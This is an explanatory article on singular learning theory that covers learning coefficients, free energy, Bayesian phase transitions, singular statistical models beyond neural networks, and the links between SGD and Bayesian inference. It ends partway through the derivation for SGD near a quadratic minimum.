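# Does singular learning theory apply beyond neural networks trained by gradient descent?

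## What is singular learning theory?

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe, professor emeritus at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed it with his students and collaborators and set it out in two books, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018). The theory uses algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, because the best parameter settings of these models form such shapes, often with crossings and corners, rather than the single point assumed in ordinary statistics.

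Neural networks are the best-known models of this kind. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, use the theory to study how structure forms inside a network during training. But Watanabe's theorems are about a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every parameter setting and revises them all as data arrive. Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps, each lowering the error on a random batch of data, and ends at one setting. Because the theorems don't involve a training algorithm, they cover many models that are not neural networks, but applying them to networks trained by SGD requires a separate argument.

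### The model, the data and the posterior

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight-line fit has two parameters, the slope and the intercept, while a large neural network has billions. The data are n independent samples from an unknown distribution q(x), called the truth. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data are seen. The likelihood of w is the probability that p(x|w) assigns to all the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to total one, which gives the updated distribution, called the posterior. The learner then predicts by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior.

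The theory measures how wrong a particular w is by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

K(w) is the average penalty per sample, in units of log-probability, for predicting with p(x|w) when the data come from q(x). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The loss L(w) is the average negative log-probability that w assigns to a fresh sample. It equals K(w) plus the entropy of q(x), a constant that no learner can reduce. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, point out that losses of this form include mean squared error and cross-entropy, which are standard in deep learning.

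The only inputs to singular learning theory are the model, the true distribution and the prior. Nobody can guarantee that a chosen model suits the data, so in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) asks for mathematics that holds for any choice of the three.

### Regular and singular models

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) defines a model as regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move in each direction, must be positive definite (and so invertible) at every parameter. A model that fails either condition is singular.

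Two small models show the difference. Both predict a number y with Gaussian noise of variance one. The first predicts y as w1·x1 + w2·x2 from two unrelated inputs. Each pair (w1, w2) gives a different distribution, so the model is regular. The second predicts y as w1·w2·x from one input. The pairs (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1) all give the prediction 6x, and at every point (w1, w2) there is a direction in which a small step leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. The Fisher information matrix is therefore not invertible anywhere, so the model is singular.

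The textbook results hold for regular models, where the posterior contracts around one best parameter as data accumulate and takes the shape of a narrowing bell curve. In singular models, the best parameters can fill a curve or a surface, and no bell curve fits the posterior. Watanabe wrote in 2012 that a model is singular whenever it contains hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules, a class far wider than neural networks.

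Some of this redundancy is trivial. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's behaviour. If all redundancy were like this, a statistician could treat equivalent settings as one and proceed as before. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, conceded this to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, but said the theory is interesting because different regions of the parameter space have different amounts and kinds of degeneracy (freedom to vary the parameters without changing the predictions). They differ because they contain qualitatively different ways of modelling the data. A Bayesian learner has to trade that freedom off against accuracy.

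### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's measure of degeneracy is a rate of shrinkage. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the parameters with K(w) below a small tolerance ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful.

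Suppose that, for both small models, the true y does not depend on the inputs. Then, up to constant factors, K = w1² + w2² for the regular model and K = w1²w2² for the singular one. Let the prior be flat on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

For K = w1² + w2², the region where K < ε is a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The exponent of ε is 1 and there is no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1 and m = 1. This λ is the regular value d/2, with d = 2.

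For K = w1²w2², K is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the minimum is a pair of axes crossing at the origin rather than a single point. The condition K < ε means that |w1·w2| < √ε. In one quarter of the square, this region has area √ε + √ε · log(1/√ε), where the second term comes from integrating √ε/w1 from √ε to 1. The total area is therefore 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). The logarithmic term dominates as ε shrinks, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the square, while the region around the axes covers about 5.6%, roughly seven hundred times as much.

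Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the same function as his first example of a singular loss. Two rules in Watanabe's 2024 review confirm both answers without integration. When K is a sum of terms in separate parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs; when K is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. The square w² has coefficient 1/2, so the sum of two squares has coefficient 1 and their product has coefficient 1/2.

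Most functions K do not split so neatly, so Watanabe's general method relies on the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates that locally turns K into a product of even powers, u1^(2k1) · u2^(2k2) · …. The prior and the stretching of volume contribute a factor |u1|^h1 · |u2|^h2 · …. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it together. Since h and k are whole numbers, λ is always a fraction. In the product example, both coordinates have h = 0 and k = 1, so they tie at 1/2 and m is 2.

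The number 2λ works as a count of effective parameters. If a loss in ten variables looks like a sum of only eight squares near its minimum, two directions are free and λ is 4. For neural networks 2λ may not be a whole number, but Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that it is still the only geometrically meaningful count. They also stress that λ is d/2 in the regular models of classical statistics, whatever the data look like, while in a singular model it depends on the true distribution and rises as that distribution becomes more complicated relative to the model.

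The prior also affects λ. Any prior that is positive at a degenerate optimum gives a λ below d/2. But Jeffreys' prior, a classical choice meant to be objective, is zero at singularities. Watanabe finds that λ is then at least d/2, so the benefit of degeneracy disappears.

Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient for models that have several solutions of different quality. It is the same volume exponent, computed only in a small ball around one local minimum of the loss. The coefficient can differ even between points of a single optimal set. For example, the function w1²w2⁴ is zero on both axes. Near a typical point with w1 = 0 it behaves like a square, with coefficient 1/2, but near a typical point with w2 = 0 it behaves like a fourth power, with coefficient 1/4. The global coefficient is the smaller one, 1/4, because nearly all the volume lies near the flatter axis, w2 =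 0. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error tolerance is halved. For the disc this is one bit per halving, and for the crossed axes it is about half a bit.

Nobody can resolve the singularities of a large network by hand, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They sample from a tempered posterior, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, and keep the samples near the trained solution. To estimate the local coefficient, they take the average rise in loss from the trained solution to the samples and multiply it by n and by the tempering factor 1/log n. Lau and colleagues draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps and adds random noise to each.

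### Free energy and generalisation error

The learning coefficient controls how well the model as a whole accounts for the data. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it assigns to a dataset, averaged over the prior. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a low free energy means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data well.

A rough calculation shows how λ gets in. Leave aside the loss of the best parameter and the accidents of the particular sample. The marginal likelihood is then the average of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. That expression is close to one where K is well below 1/n and close to zero where K is much larger, so the average is about V(1/n), the volume of parameters that n samples cannot yet rule out. By the volume law this is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm and putting the loss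 back gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

Here L is the best parameter's average loss on the sample. The first term measures how poorly that parameter fits the data, and it grows in proportion to the sample size. The second term penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. In a regular model λ is d/2, and the first two terms reduce to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models. The BIC would almost never select a deep network, because d is enormous. Murfet and colleagues call this use of the BIC a mathematical error, because the approximation behind it holds only for regular models. With λ in place of d/2, a network with a huge number of parameters can still have a low free energy.

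The formula also determines how well the learner predicts new data. The expected generalisation error, measured as the divergence from the truth to the learner's averaged prediction, equals the expected increase in free energy from one more sample, minus the entropy of the truth. One more sample increases the λ log n term by about λ/n, which gives Watanabe's result that the expected error is about λ/n. After 1,000 samples, the regular two-parameter model above has an expected error of about 0.001, and the singular one about 0.0005. This result holds for a learner that averages over the posterior. If the learner keeps only the single most probable parameter, Murfet and colleagues report, the error is still a constant divided by n, but in singular models that constant is generally larger than λ. In regular models the two methods do equally well to leading order.

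Both results require the parameters to lie in a bounded, closed region and the log-probabilities to be analytic in the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. Networks built from units with a kink at zero do not always meet the second condition. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that the loss of one small network of this type was analytic at many of the solutions that mattered but not at others. Lau and colleagues add that the standard assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that mathematicians can relax most of them case by case.

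The simplest version of the theory also assumes realisability, meaning that some parameter reproduces the truth exactly. When none does, K measures the excess loss over the best available parameter, and the generalisation error levels off at a fixed floor plus λ/n. The theory then relies on a weaker condition called relatively finite variance. This requires that all the best parameters give the same distribution, and that the log-probability ratio between that distribution and any nearby one has a mean square no larger than a constant times its mean. Realisability guarantees this condition, but Watanabe notes that a singular model that cannot reproduce the truth need not satisfy it. The free energy can then follow a different law. Lau and colleagues say that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for experiments on real data.

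Finally, the results are limits in which n grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. This limit does not suit modern networks well, since, as Watanabe remarks, even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the theory as inherently asymptotic and aims to develop a finite-sample version. It also observes that the volume analysis works for general loss functions, so the geometry does not depend on the loss being a log-probability.

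### Bayesian phase transitions

The free energy formula also applies to regions of the parameter space. If we divide the space into regions, each around a local minimum of the loss, then each region has a local free energy F that depends on its loss and its local learning coefficient. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy usually holds almost all the probability. Because the fit term grows like n while the complexity term grows like log n, the region that holds most of the probability can change as data accumulate.

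For example, solution A might have a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 10. A fits the data less closely but is more degenerate. If we keep only the two main terms, their free energies are 0.10n + 2 log n and 0.09n + 10 log n, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Samples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | A |
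| 5,000 | 517.0 | 535.2 | A |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 | level |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 992.1 | B |

B overtakes A when its better fit outweighs its extra complexity. This happens when 0.01n = 8 log n, at about n = 7,100. At 1,000 samples the odds favour A by more than 10^19 to one, although B is the more accurate solution. The shift to B is abrupt. Near the crossing, roughly every 110 further samples multiply the odds for B by about 2.7, so the odds go from 100 to one for A at about 6,600 samples to 100 to one for B at about 7,600. By 10,000 samples they favour B by hundreds of billions to one. Chen and colleagues call such a shift a Bayesian phase transition.

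*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states the general rule that a critical dataset size exists whenever one solution has both a lower loss and a higher λ than its rival. The typical transition therefore lowers the loss and raises complexity. If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the fit terms cancel and the more degenerate solution becomes more probable as n grows. With coefficients of 2 and 10, the odds in its favour rise like n⁸. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) points out that a transition towards lower complexity can then occur if terms of lower order than log n initially favour the more complex solution, because the log n term outweighs them as n grows.

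Terms that the formula leaves out can also shift the point at which an ordinary transition occurs. In the example, a difference of 5 between the two bounded remainders would move the crossing by more than 500 samples. The calculation also uses average losses, and the gap between A and B on a particular dataset would differ somewhat by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a tension in using a formula that is exact only for unlimited data to predict a switch at a finite n. It may be hard to tell from theory alone whether the prediction is reliable in a given system.

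Chen and colleagues tested this prediction on a small network that has to squeeze six inputs through two internal dimensions and reconstruct them. Its solutions assign the inputs directions in the plane, arranged as regular polygons. The pentagon represents five of the six inputs, with a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. Its λ is higher by 1.5 because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, each of which adds 0.5 to λ. The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would shift from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each size, and saw the shift between 600 and 700. Below 400 data points, their method for sorting solutions into polygons became unreliable, and they advise against reading much into the agreement there. The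 test covers only one very small network, but it shows the predicted jump in a real posterior, close to the predicted dataset size.

In these results, "learning" refers to how a posterior changes as the dataset grows, not how a model changes over a training run. Murfet told Filan that the step from the first to the second has no rigorous justification. Levine likewise describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) relies on the correspondence between the two in its experiments, and calls it a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support.

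How far singular learning theory applies beyond neural networks trained by gradient descent therefore depends first on which learners have singular models, in which competing solutions differ in degeneracy. It also depends on which of those learners end up roughly where a Bayesian posterior would put most of its probability, whatever procedure they use to learn.

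## Which models besides neural networks does it cover?

Models with hidden variables, such as a patient's group or a document's topic, are usually singular because the data often leave some parameters of the hidden part undetermined. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) lists mixtures, matrix factorisations, Boltzmann machines, Markov models and topic models alongside neural networks, and cites work on the learning coefficients of each. The results for mixtures of normal distributions go back to 2003.

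### A mixture worked in full

A mixture model assumes that each observation comes from one of several distributions, without a record of which. Take

p(x|a, b) = (1 − a)·N(0, 1) + a·N(b, 1)

where N(b, 1) is the normal distribution with mean b and variance one. In this model, a fraction a of the population is shifted by an amount b. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, use it as a simple illustration of a singular model. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1), so that nobody is shifted. The model reproduces this exactly if a = 0, whatever b is, and also if b = 0, whatever a is. The best parameters therefore form two crossing lines, and the Fisher information matrix is not invertible on either of them.

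λ depends on the shape of K near these lines. The model's density divided by the true density is 1 + a·(exp(bx − b²/2) − 1). When the second term is small, K is about half the average of that term's square, which is a²(exp(b²) − 1)/2, or roughly a²b²/2 for small b. As long as b stays in a bounded range, K lies between two constant multiples of a²b². Constant factors do not affect λ, and a²b² is the crossed-axes function from the previous section, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

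The BIC penalty is ½ log n per parameter, or log n for the two parameters here. At n = 1,000 that is 6.91. The penalty in the singular formula is ½ log n − log log n, which is 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52. The difference is 5.39, so the BIC understates the mixture's marginal likelihood by a factor of about 218.

That comparison leaves out the bounded remainders, which matter at this sample size. Averaging exp(−nK) directly over a flat prior includes them. The penalty is then 1.82 for K = a²b²/2, with a between 0 and 1 and b between −1 and 1, and 6.46 for a regular model with K = (w1² + w2²)/2 and both parameters between −1 and 1. This makes the factor about 100 rather than 218, which is still a large error for a criterion meant to compare models.

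If the true distribution were a genuine mixture, say with a = 0.4 and b = 2, only that pair of values would reproduce it. Then λ would be 1 and the BIC's penalty would be correct. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, tested this dependence on the true distribution in a slightly larger mixture, in which both means are free. That model has three parameters, so the BIC's coefficient is 3/2. This equals λ when the data come from two distinct normal distributions, but λ is only 3/4 when they come from one.

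We can derive the 3/4 from the rules for sums and products. Let c be the mean of one component, b the distance to the other component's mean, and a the other component's weight. To match N(0, 1), the overall mean c + ab must be zero, and so must the extra variance a(1 − a)b². When a is not close to one, K therefore behaves like (c + ab)² + a²b⁴. If we use c + ab as a coordinate in place of c, the first term is a plain square with coefficient 1/2. The second has coefficient 1/4, and the sum is 3/4. Watanabe works through the same function in his 2012 paper, where it comes from a small neural network, so a mixture of two bell curves and a neural network can lead to the same mathematical problem.

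Drton and Plummer then simulated 200 datasets at each of six sample sizes n between 50 and 100, and estimated each marginal likelihood with ten million draws from the prior. They plotted twice the log marginal likelihood, minus twice the log-likelihood of the true distribution, against log n, which should give a slope of −2λ. For data from two normals the slope was −2.98, where theory predicts −3. For data from one normal it was −1.62, where singular learning theory predicts −1.5 and the BIC predicts −3. So the formula was a good guide even at these sample sizes, although it describes the limit of infinite data.

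Gaussian mixtures do not quite meet the analyticity condition of Watanabe's main theorem. An additional bounding argument extends the theorem to mixtures whose components share a known variance, but Drton and Plummer knew of no explicit treatment of the case with unknown variances.

### Coefficients for other models

Reduced-rank regression predicts several outputs from several inputs through a matrix of limited rank, written as a product BA of two smaller matrices. The model is singular because doubling A and halving B leaves the product unchanged, and it becomes more degenerate when the true rank is lower than the model allows. It is one of the simplest forms of matrix factorisation. A two-layer neural network with linear units computes the same thing, so the model is similar to the networks of the previous section.

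Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived the exact coefficients in 2005, and one of them is easy to check by hand. Suppose the model has three inputs, five outputs and rank one, and the inputs actually have no effect on the outputs. Then K behaves like the product of a sum of five squares and a sum of three squares. These factors have coefficients 5/2 and 3/2, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two, so λ = 3/2. The BIC would use 7/2, because the 5×3 matrices of rank one form a seven-dimensional set.

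A mixture of binomial distributions can be pictured as a bag of i coins with unknown biases. Each observation is the number of heads in k tosses of a coin drawn at random. If only j coins are needed, the model can give a surplus coin zero probability of being drawn, or the same bias as another coin. Keisuke Yamazaki and Watanabe showed that λ = i − 5/4 when there is one surplus coin. For more than one, Drton and Plummer give the upper bound (i + 3j − 2)/4, from work by Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) derives the same bound by studying smooth points of the set of best parameters, where no lines or surfaces cross.

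Latent class analysis is the simplest Bayesian network with a hidden variable. It assumes that people fall into unobserved classes and that, within a class, their answers to r yes-or-no questions are independent. A surplus class can be empty, which frees all r of its answer probabilities, or it can duplicate another class, which frees only the division of people between the two. The prior on class sizes affects which of these dominates. Statisticians usually choose a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter φ favours empty classes when it is small and equal sizes when it is large. For i classes where j would do, Drton and Plummer's bounds combine to

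λ ≤ ½ [jr + j − 1 + (i − j)·min(φ, r/2)]

so each surplus class adds at most φ/2 to the bound until φ reaches r/2, and r/4 after that. Watanabe describes a phase transition of this kind in mixture models, in which the posterior moves to a different set of parameters as φ changes. Here the prior causes the shift, whereas in the transitions of the previous section the growing dataset did.

| Model | Truth | Coefficient in the BIC | Learning coefficient |
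|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mixture, one free mean | One normal | 1 | 1/2 |
| Normal mixture, two free means | One normal | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| Rank-3 regression, 3 inputs, 5 outputs | Rank 1 | 15/2 | 11/2 |
| Binomial mixture, 4 coins, at least 7 tosses | 2 coins | 7/2 | at most 2 |
| Latent classes, 8 questions, 4 classes, φ = 1 | 3 classes | 35/2 | at most 27/2 |

Topic models are closely related to matrix factorisation. Latent Dirichlet allocation, the best-known one, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. The word probabilities are a product of two matrices whose columns must each sum to one. Hayashi (2020), in *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, proved that the model's generalisation error is that of a matrix factorisation plus a penalty due to this constraint.

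In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes step by step and produces the data. A model with one state too many can split a state into two identical copies. A Boltzmann machine is a network of random on-off units, some of them hidden. If a hidden unit has no connection to the rest, its bias doesn't affect the data. Both models are singular for the same reason as mixtures. Yamazaki and Watanabe derived upper bounds for Boltzmann machines.

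Finding exact coefficients is slow because each family of models needs its own resolution of singularities. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) calls the task challenging and offers statistical estimators instead. Factor analysis, which explains correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors, is more than a century old, but its coefficients were still a research topic in 2025 (*Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*). The theory covers a very wide class of models, but for many of them it gives a bound or an estimation method instead of an exact value.

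### Tools for choosing models

Statisticians use the theory mainly to compare models, and they can often do so without knowing λ. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) uses the data and parameter samples from the ordinary posterior to estimate how well a Bayesian learner will predict new data. For each observation, the statistician averages the probabilities that the samples assign to it, takes the negative logarithm of that average, and adds the variance of the observation's log-probability across the samples. WAIC is the mean of these sums over the dataset. The variance term is needed because testing a model on the data used to fit it makes its predictions look better than they would be on new data.

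In a regular model that contains the truth, WAIC agrees with Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which adds d/n to the training loss. In singular models AIC is invalid, but WAIC still estimates the expected loss on new data. For independent samples, WAIC is equivalent in the limit to leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others. But WAIC can mislead on individual datasets. Watanabe proves that WAIC and the true loss, each measured from its own baseline, sum to about 2λ/n, so a dataset on which the learner generalises unusually badly tends to produce an unusually good WAIC.

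The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy by averaging the total negative log-probability of the data over samples from a tempered posterior, which gives the data weight β = 1/log n. At weight β, this average exceeds the value for the best parameter by about λ/β. Setting β = 1/log n makes the excess λ log n, the complexity term in the free energy formula. Watanabe also proved that exactly one β makes the average equal the free energy, and that this β approaches 1/log n as n grows.

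By comparing the averages at two values of β, he could estimate λ as well. The local estimates that researchers now make for neural networks descend from this method. Watanabe tested it on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of three, using 100 datasets of 500 observations:

| Rank of the model | Half the number of parameters | Theoretical λ | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
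| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

WBIC chose the true rank on all 100 datasets. The estimates of λ are slightly low for the larger models, which Watanabe attributes to terms smaller than log n. In *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015) later found that WBIC generally performs adequately with informative priors but can systematically overestimate the marginal likelihood, particularly in small samples. In *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Imai (2019) identified a term responsible for this bias and reduced the bias by correcting for that term.

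Drton and Plummer's singular BIC uses known values of λ instead of sampling. This creates a circular problem. To score a mixture of two normals, we need its λ, which depends on whether the truth has one component or two, and that is what we wanted to find out. Drton and Plummer therefore compute a score under each possibility and average the scores, weighting each possibility by its own estimated marginal likelihood. The inputs are the maximum likelihood of every candidate model and a table of λ and m for every combination of model and possible truth.

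Suppose we have 1,000 observations and two candidate models, N(0, 1) and the mixture with one free mean. The best-fitting mixture makes the data 7.4 times as probable as N(0, 1) does. We set the marginal likelihood of N(0, 1) to one. If N(0, 1) is the truth, the mixture's marginal likelihood is about 7.4 × log n/√n = 1.61. If the truth is a genuine mixture, the estimate is 7.4/n = 0.0074. The singular BIC takes a weighted average of these two values, giving 1.61 a weight of one and 0.0074 a weight of x, the mixture's own unknown score. Solving x = (1.61 + 0.0074x)/(1 + x) gives x ≈ 0.87. The singular BIC therefore scores the two models almost equally, while the ordinary BIC would use 0.0074 and favour N(0, 1) by 135 to one.

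Drton and Plummer's simulations also showed the ordinary BIC's bias towards small models. They generated data from 10×15 regression matrices of rank five. With 300 observations, the singular BIC found the correct rank in the vast majority of 200 trials, while the BIC chose rank three or four in nearly all of them. With 1,000 observations, both were almost always right. WBIC's choices varied more, but Drton and Plummer used default priors for it and thought tuning would help. When they lacked exact coefficients, as with binomial mixtures, they used upper bounds. The singular BIC still needed less data than the BIC to find the true number of components.

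### When the posterior is only approximate

These coefficients all describe exact Bayesian inference, which often takes too much computation. Many practitioners instead use variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. For mixtures, the usual family treats the parameters as independent of the hidden labels, which record the component that produced each observation. The algorithm minimises the variational free energy, which is never below the true free energy. The difference between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the approximation to the true posterior over labels and parameters.

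Watanabe and Watanabe (2006), in *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation*, worked out how fast the variational free energy grows. They considered a mixture of K normal distributions in M dimensions with known variances and a Dirichlet prior with parameter φ on the weights. If the truth is a single normal distribution and φ is at most (M + 1)/2, their upper and lower bounds both have the log n coefficient

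(K − 1)φ + M/2

For two one-dimensional components with a flat prior on the weights, K = 2, M = 1 and φ = 1, so the coefficient is 3/2. This is the same as the BIC's coefficient and twice the exact Bayesian value of 3/4. The lower bound also contains a term for how closely the variational estimate fits noise in the sample. But Drton and Plummer report that likelihood gains from fitting noise in Gaussian mixtures are of order log log n, which is too small to change the coefficient.

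The gap between the approximation and the true posterior therefore grows like ¾ log n, apart from smaller terms. That term is about 5.2 at a thousand observations and 10.4 at a million, so more data makes the approximation worse by this measure. Variational Bayes can still keep some of the benefit of degeneracy. With the same prior in ten dimensions, its coefficient for two components is 6, compared with 10.5 for the BIC. These figures do not directly give the prediction error of variational Bayes, because the link between free energy and generalisation error holds for exact Bayesian averaging.

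Watanabe and Watanabe (2005), in *Variational Bayesian Stochastic Complexity of Mixture Models*, derived the corresponding growth law for mixtures of exponential families, so the result is not limited to mixtures of normals. Exponential families include most textbook distributions. In his 2022 survey, Sumio Watanabe says that the log n coefficients of the variational and Bayesian free energies differ in singular cases.

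Bhattacharya and colleagues found an exception. They studied mean-field inference, the form of variational Bayes that treats all parameters as independent, and proved that it recovers the correct λ if K is already a product of even powers of the coordinates, even though the parameters are far from independent under the true posterior. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist locally, but practitioners rarely know them, so they work with the original parameters and hidden labels. The size of the mismatch therefore depends on the model, the coordinates and the family of approximations.

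Practical algorithms other than SGD can also depart from Watanabe's theory. Variational Bayes, unlike SGD, was designed to approximate the posterior, yet its coefficient can differ from the Bayesian one by a factor of two.

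## Why might stochastic gradient descent behave like Bayesian inference?

No computer can do exact Bayesian inference on a network with billions of parameters, because it would have to keep a probability for every setting of those parameters. The theorems of singular learning theory therefore cover no large network in use unless Bayesian inference can be linked to SGD or another algorithm that people can run. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. Answering it would still not explain why neural networks learn better than other singular models.

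One way to connect SGD to Bayesian inference is to start from a sampling algorithm that reaches the posterior if it runs long enough. The theory would then need a geometric quantity that controls how long this takes, just as λ controls how many samples a Bayesian learner needs. A more direct way is to treat SGD's own random path as a sampler and work out what distribution it settles into.

In *My impression of singular learning theory*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil treats SGD as a random walk over parameter settings whose long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss and β is a constant that depends on the learning rate (the size of each step). If many settings implement the same function, their probabilities add up, so SGD finds that function more often. Erdil argues that the functions implemented by many settings are the simple ones.

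A commenter on the post replied that this idea goes back to the 1990s and needs no algebraic geometry. According to the commenter, singular learning theory adds the claim that volume clusters around singular points, where branches of the optimal set cross. The commenter could see why SGD would settle in broad basins, but knew of no mechanism that would draw it to the crossings. Erdil answered that exp(−βL) already depends on the whole shape of the loss, so a learner with that long-run distribution needs no further mechanism.

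On the crossed axes, every optimal point gives the same prediction, yet the theory singles out the origin. Erdil accepted that the most singular points dominate when data are unlimited, but asked why it matters which parameters dominate if they all implement the same function. It doesn't matter in this example, but it would if the optimal set contained functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, because the bias towards singular points would then affect how the network generalises.

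Erdil's answer to the commenter works only if SGD has this long-run distribution and gets close to it within a realistic training run, and neither is obvious for a singular model.

### Langevin dynamics

The exponential distribution comes from physics, where the Langevin equation describes a particle that slides downhill while random collisions knock it about:

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

Here X is the particle's position, V is the height of the landscape, and B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The first term pushes the particle down the slope, and β sets the strength of the push. The second term shakes the particle equally in all directions.

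In a large cloud of such particles with density p, the downhill push carries particles towards low ground at a rate βp∇V, while the shaking spreads them from crowded places to empty ones at a rate ∇p. The cloud stops changing when the two flows cancel, so that ∇p = −βp∇V. The solution is p proportional to exp(−βV).

If V is the average negative log-probability that parameters assign to n samples, and β = n, then exp(−nV) is the likelihood and the long-run distribution is the posterior for a flat prior. A different prior adds a small term to V, and a smaller β gives a tempered posterior. These results hold even when V is not quadratic and its minimum is not a single point. Singular learning theory would therefore apply to a Langevin learner that was confined to a bounded region and ran for long enough.

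SGLD turns this equation into an algorithm. It computes gradients on random batches of data, so the gradients are noisy too. The variance from this gradient noise is proportional to the square of the step size, while the variance from the added noise is proportional to the step size. As the steps shrink, the added noise therefore dominates and the distribution of the samples approaches the posterior, but small steps also explore slowly.

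In practice, researchers often keep the step size fixed. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated that SGLD then overestimates the spread of the posterior near a quadratic minimum, because the gradient noise adds to the noise SGLD adds deliberately. The same bias can affect SGLD-based estimates of λ.

The noise in ordinary SGD comes only from the choice of batch, so its size and direction depend on the data and the current parameters.

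### SGD near a quadratic minimum

When SGD runs at a constant learning rate, the parameters first move towards an optimum and then bounce around it. Mandt and colleagues proposed using this bouncing as a sampler that needs little compute, and choosing the learning rate that brings the distribution of the parameters closest to the posterior.

The derivation makes four assumptions. The gradient noise is Gaussian, which is plausible for large batches because each gradient averages over many samples. The noise covariance C is constant in the small region that SGD visits. The steps are small enough for a continuous equation to approximate them. The loss in that region is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction, so its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian A, is positive definite.

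Under these assumptions the bouncing settles into a Gaussian distribution. With learning rate η and batches of S samples, its covariance Σ satisfies

AΣ + ΣA = (η/S)·C

The posterior in the same region is a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹/n. With a single parameter, SGD has variance ηC/(2SA) and the posterior has variance 1/(nA). The two variances are equal when η = 2S/(nC). For 10,000 samples, batches of 100 and C = 1, η is 0.02. Doubling this rate doubles the variance of SGD, which then matches a posterior that gives each observation half the weight, so the learning rate acts as the temperature of a tempered posterior.

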